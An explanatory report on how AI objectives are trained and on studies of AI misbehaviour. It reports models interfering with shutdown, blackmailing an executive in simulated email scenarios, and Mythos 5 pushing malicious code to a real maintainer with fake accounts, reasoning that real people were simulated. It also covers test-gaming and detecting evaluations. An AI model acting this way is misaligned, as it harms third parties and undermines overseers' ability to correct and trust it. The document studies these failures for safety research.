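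### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to bystanders when an assistant helps a single user. They generated 400 small grids containing boxes and walls, in which the user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

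| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The 96% came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever the bystander might get in the user's way. Yang and colleagues think the assistants trained on empowerment froze the bystander less often because their training already treated the bystander as moving at random, so its movements didn't count as interference.

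The percentages count losses of any size, and real bystanders would adapt or complain. But the experiment shows that both approaches have the problem, since inferring one user's goal is close to what an assistance-game robot does. When the researchers trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 grids where the original assistant had done harm, and the rest showed no significant change. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

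Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups would count the bystander, and count them heavily if they were frozen, but nobody has reported testing it on these grids. Designers would still have to decide who belongs to the group and how to set ξ. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also suggests a compromise with assistance games, in which the machine starts by weighting all possible goals equally and then gives more weight to those that seem likely from the person's behaviour. The faster it shifts the weights, the more it helps with the person's present goal and the less it protects their ability to choose another.

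## Whether language models pursue fixed objectives, 2022 to 2026

The AI systems that most people use in 2026 are language models, not assistance-game robots or maximisers of human power. Developers train them in stages, with a different objective at each stage.

### How a current model is trained

In the first stage, pretraining, a model works through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the objective with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, including "chocolate". The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

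loss = −(1/n) Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.30. If the model had given "chocolate" 4%, the loss would have been 2.07.

This objective measures how well the model matches text, whether or not the text is true. If three in ten documents that name Australia's capital give it as Sydney, the model minimizes its loss by assigning Sydney a 30% probability.

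In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which made a further stage standard. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its own answers to the same questions. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that predicts those rankings:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters should prefer an answer that scores 3 to one that scores 2 about 73% of the time. The developers then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The objective at this stage is a prediction of what raters will like, so a wrong answer that sounds right to them can score as well as a correct one.

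The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The reward might be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A common method has the model make several attempts and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely, including any steps that didn't help. A program that only satisfies the tests gets the same reward as one that does its job.

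Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, and later training lets the model access it. The surrounding software, such as tools for running code, lets the model apply that knowledge.

All three objectives are fixed in the standard model's sense. Developers revise them between rounds of training, often using feedback from users, but a user's complaint doesn't change the loss function or the reward while the model is answering.

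### The record of pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is a logarithm, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

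The record is also evidence that prediction wasn't always the main source of progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

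The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase doubts. Even if the acceleration is real, the loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though Raschka finds that it tracks how capable the models seem in practice. Subject to those reservations, minimising a single number still drives progress in 2026, much as it did for the networks that read zip codes.

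### Objective, instruction and goal

A language model's training objectives differ from the instruction a user gives it, and both may differ from any goal the trained model acts on. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a payroll program. The model was trained to predict text, please raters and pass tests. It might act to repair the program, to make the visible tests pass, or to do whatever programmers in its training text usually did next.

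A language model working on a payroll program might be trying to repair it, trying to pass its tests, or imitating programmers. All three usually lead to the same actions during training. But if a test wrongly expects overtime to be paid at the normal rate, a model trying to repair the program should report the faulty test, while one trying to pass the tests should make the program underpay staff. An imitator might do either, depending on what programmers tend to do.

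The instruction makes a language model more flexible than a route planner. A driver who prefers the coast road can say so, and the model may suggest coastal routes from then on without any change to its weights. Russell wants machines to use this kind of information about preferences, received at run time. Whether the model gives the driver's preference the right importance depends on what it learned in training.

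### Goals absorbed from people

In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective", and that this makes matters worse. Developers train them to imitate people, and people have goals. The simplest way to reproduce the behaviour of a goal-driven system may be to have similar goals, so Russell expects language models to acquire human goals and pursue them on their own behalf. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, a normal human goal that is deviant in a machine.

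The harm depends on whether the goal is common or indexical, a distinction Russell drew in an earlier talk excerpted in New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023). When anyone achieves a common goal, such as mitigating climate change, everyone who has that goal is satisfied. An indexical goal refers to the one who has it. If a machine wanted to rule the universe and succeeded, a person with the same ambition would not be satisfied. Russell concluded, "Imitation learning is not alignment."

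Imitation doesn't have to work this way, because the text comes from millions of people who want incompatible things. A good predictor has to represent many goals and switch between them according to who is writing. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a chatbot that proposes marriage may be continuing a conversation that has started to read like a romance. That would still be a problem for the user, but the goal might disappear when the conversation ends. Russell's argument is also about imitation, but later stages of training reward results, which makes the training more like that of the reinforcement learners he contrasted with language models.

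Alexander Turner, who proved theorems about agents that maximise reward, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training a model with reward need not produce such an agent. Training uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, which strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. A model rewarded for correct proofs might learn to check each line without ever representing the reward or trying to get more of it. This is a good objection to assuming that a reward function describes a trained model's objective. It doesn't rule out a model that pursues reward, since a model able to work out how its developers grade it could score well by aiming for the grade.

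### Whether training delivers its objective

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that this assumption is almost certainly false for any real system. Their argument uses a standard way of splitting a model's loss on new cases into parts, illustrated here with invented numbers.

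| Predictor | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| The best conceivable | 1.00 |
| The best that this network could represent | 1.05 |
| The network's best fit to its training text | 1.12 |
| The one that training actually found | 1.20 |

The step from 1.00 to 1.05 is the approximation error, which arises because the network is finite. The next 0.07 is the estimation error, which arises because the training text is only a sample. The last 0.08 is the optimisation error, which arises because developers stop training before finding the best fit. Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be negative, but the optimisation error sometimes can be. Stopping early sometimes improves predictions on new cases, because the model has had less chance to memorise its examples. Their main point still holds, since a real model will almost never match the best conceivable one.

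A model can miss its objective without pursuing a different one. A chess program that overlooks a winning move still has winning as its objective. Maier and colleagues therefore put most weight on the estimation error, since a limited sample changes what the model learns to do. They cite an image classifier that learned to recognise insects partly by the leaves around them and could fail when the background was unusual. The training images didn't distinguish "insect" from "insect on a leaf", just as the *CoinRun* levels didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

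They combine this gap with the difficulty of writing down what people want, and appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it hard enough. Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies, so they conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

The argument shows that the gap exists much more convincingly than it shows that the gap leads to catastrophe. Every spam filter also fails the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, but most are useful. The danger depends on how large the gap is and whether further training makes it worse in ways that harm people. Maier and colleagues reply that without a mathematical description of the gap, nobody can tell a harmless one from one that leads to disaster. But being unable to rule out a disaster doesn't make it likely, so the case for a limit also depends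 on how much harm a failure could do and how trained models actually behave.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

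The achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. The researchers estimate it by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 17, and the model gets 16.5, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of that limited skill.

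The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three related tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but still fell short of what it could achieve.

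The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the formula measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so a model that measures only once might be pursuing brevity rather than lacking a goal. The eight models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The researchers left out models that reason at length because these often invented the results of their actions.

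Looking inside a model could help settle which goal it is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, as it moved through a grid towards a target. The model's performance depended on how hard the grid was and hardly changed with irrelevant features of the layout. Its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the target's. Before the model reasoned about a move, this activity also contained information about longer plans. After the reasoning, the activity related more to the next action.

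One would expect this of a system that represents a goal and plans towards it. However, transplanting internal activity from one run into another did not reliably change the model's moves. The map may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the transplants may have altered only part of what it uses. The goal also came from the instructions, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether training had given the model goals of its own.

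### Resisting shutdown

In mid-2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

This resembles Russell's coffee-fetching robot, since the model couldn't finish the problems if the computer was off. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied. However, Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that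 several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

So there is little reason to infer that these models have a will to live, and some reason to think they gave too much weight to finishing the task. The ambiguity of the instructions is only partly reassuring, because people give ambiguous instructions all the time. A cautious assistant that was unsure whether it was allowed to override a shutdown would let the shutdown happen.

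Another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies. The company planned to replace the model or had plans that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models from every developer in the study at least sometimes acted to harm the company or its staff. In the best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs.

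Critics replied that the models were role-playing. The researchers had written a story with a threat, a secret and very few ways out, and a model trained on fiction might continue it the way such stories usually go. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it treated the scenario as a harmless test. It doesn't rule out role-play, since a model can write that a scene is real while staying in character. Even a model that is only role-playing can do harm if it controls a real email account.

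### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running routine hacking exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then normal in its tests, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

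During the run, the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced wording that wrongly implied a simulation, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack was acceptable.

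With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

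| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Some of the low figures are more reassuring than others. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mainly cited practical obstacles in their written reasoning. The other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89%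 of its runs it correctly concluded that the results of its actions were fabricated.

### Explaining the incident

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. They collected 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, though many real programmers use them. It also treated dates in 2026 as evidence of an artificial world, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

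The researchers suggest that training may favour models that reason this way. Suppose a model can complete a training task only by taking a step that would be wrong if the people involved were real. An attempt that stops gets a reward of 0, and an attempt that decides the people aren't real and carries on gets 1. Over many such tasks, training would make the model more likely to decide that the people aren't real, whether or not that was true. The researchers had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they call their evidence for this explanation relatively indirect.

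Misleading instructions explain more of the models' behaviour in some other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet. A person given the same assurance might also have dismissed early signs that the targets were real. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, though most of those transcripts would have given the models no opportunity for one. But in the AISI replays, the researchers removed the misleading wording and added accurate information, and Mythos 5 still continued.

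The summary may also have had an effect, because it described an attack already under way. A system trained to continue text consistently might carry on with the plan in its notes without considering whether it was still justified. Direct questions interrupt that pattern, which could be why the answers were better than the actions. But the summary's effect can't explain all the differences between models, since Opus 5.5 didn't continue the attack when it resumed from the same kind of summary.

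The behaviour fits part of the standard model. Mythos 5 treated the exercise as its objective, and evidence about other people's interests changed its answers but not its actions, much as a satellite navigation system never reconsiders its destination. Its objective, however, came from an instruction, not from a reward function written into the machine, and an explicit prohibition stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs. A machine that resisted every correction to its objective would have ignored or worked around the prohibition far more often.

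### Constitutions and character

Developers have responded to the limits of ratings and test scores partly by writing down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and the model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgements replaced many of the human ratings used to train the reward model.

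Anthropic's current constitution describes how Claude should act and why. The company also trains general character traits, such as honesty and curiosity, that should carry over to situations nobody listed. It hopes that a model that has learned the reasons for a rule will apply it sensibly in a new case, just as a courier paid a bonus for speed knows not to drive on the pavement.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether such training carries over to new situations. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those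 in the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits.

That last result is a small example of optimising a proxy. The direct training taught the model to do well on the test, whereas the advice seems to have taught it something more general. But the main test used fictional dilemmas, and good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how a model will behave after hours on a difficult task with real tools.

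Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*). He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results are compatible with this, since they show only that some methods generalise better than others. His account also fits the AISI replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

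### A new kind of objective or another proxy

A constitution can include instructions that are hard to express as a reward function, such as to ask when unsure, to defer when people correct the model, and to treat the model's own principles as open to revision. The model also interprets the constitution case by case, taking into account what people say to it. A model that did all this reliably would be closer to the machine Russell wants than to a planner with a fixed objective.

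But the constitution affects the weights only through training, and training still needs a number to improve. If the model learns to imitate documents, that number is the prediction loss. If it learns from judgements about which answer fits the constitution better, the number is a score that predicts those judgements. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 50 wrong. If the mistakes are random, they will mostly cancel out. If 45 of them favour the more confident answer, the model will learn to sound confident as well as to follow the constitution. Part of what the designers want can be lost when they write the constitution, when judges apply it, and when the score is fitted to the judgements.

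So the method still follows the standard model, even when the intended behaviour does not. This matters most for the off switch. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to wait for the person as it becomes more confident. A model trained to accept correction could keep doing so even when confident, which would be an advantage over the assistance game. But no theorem guarantees that it will. When asked, Mythos 5 could usually recognise that an attack was wrong and still carry on with it.
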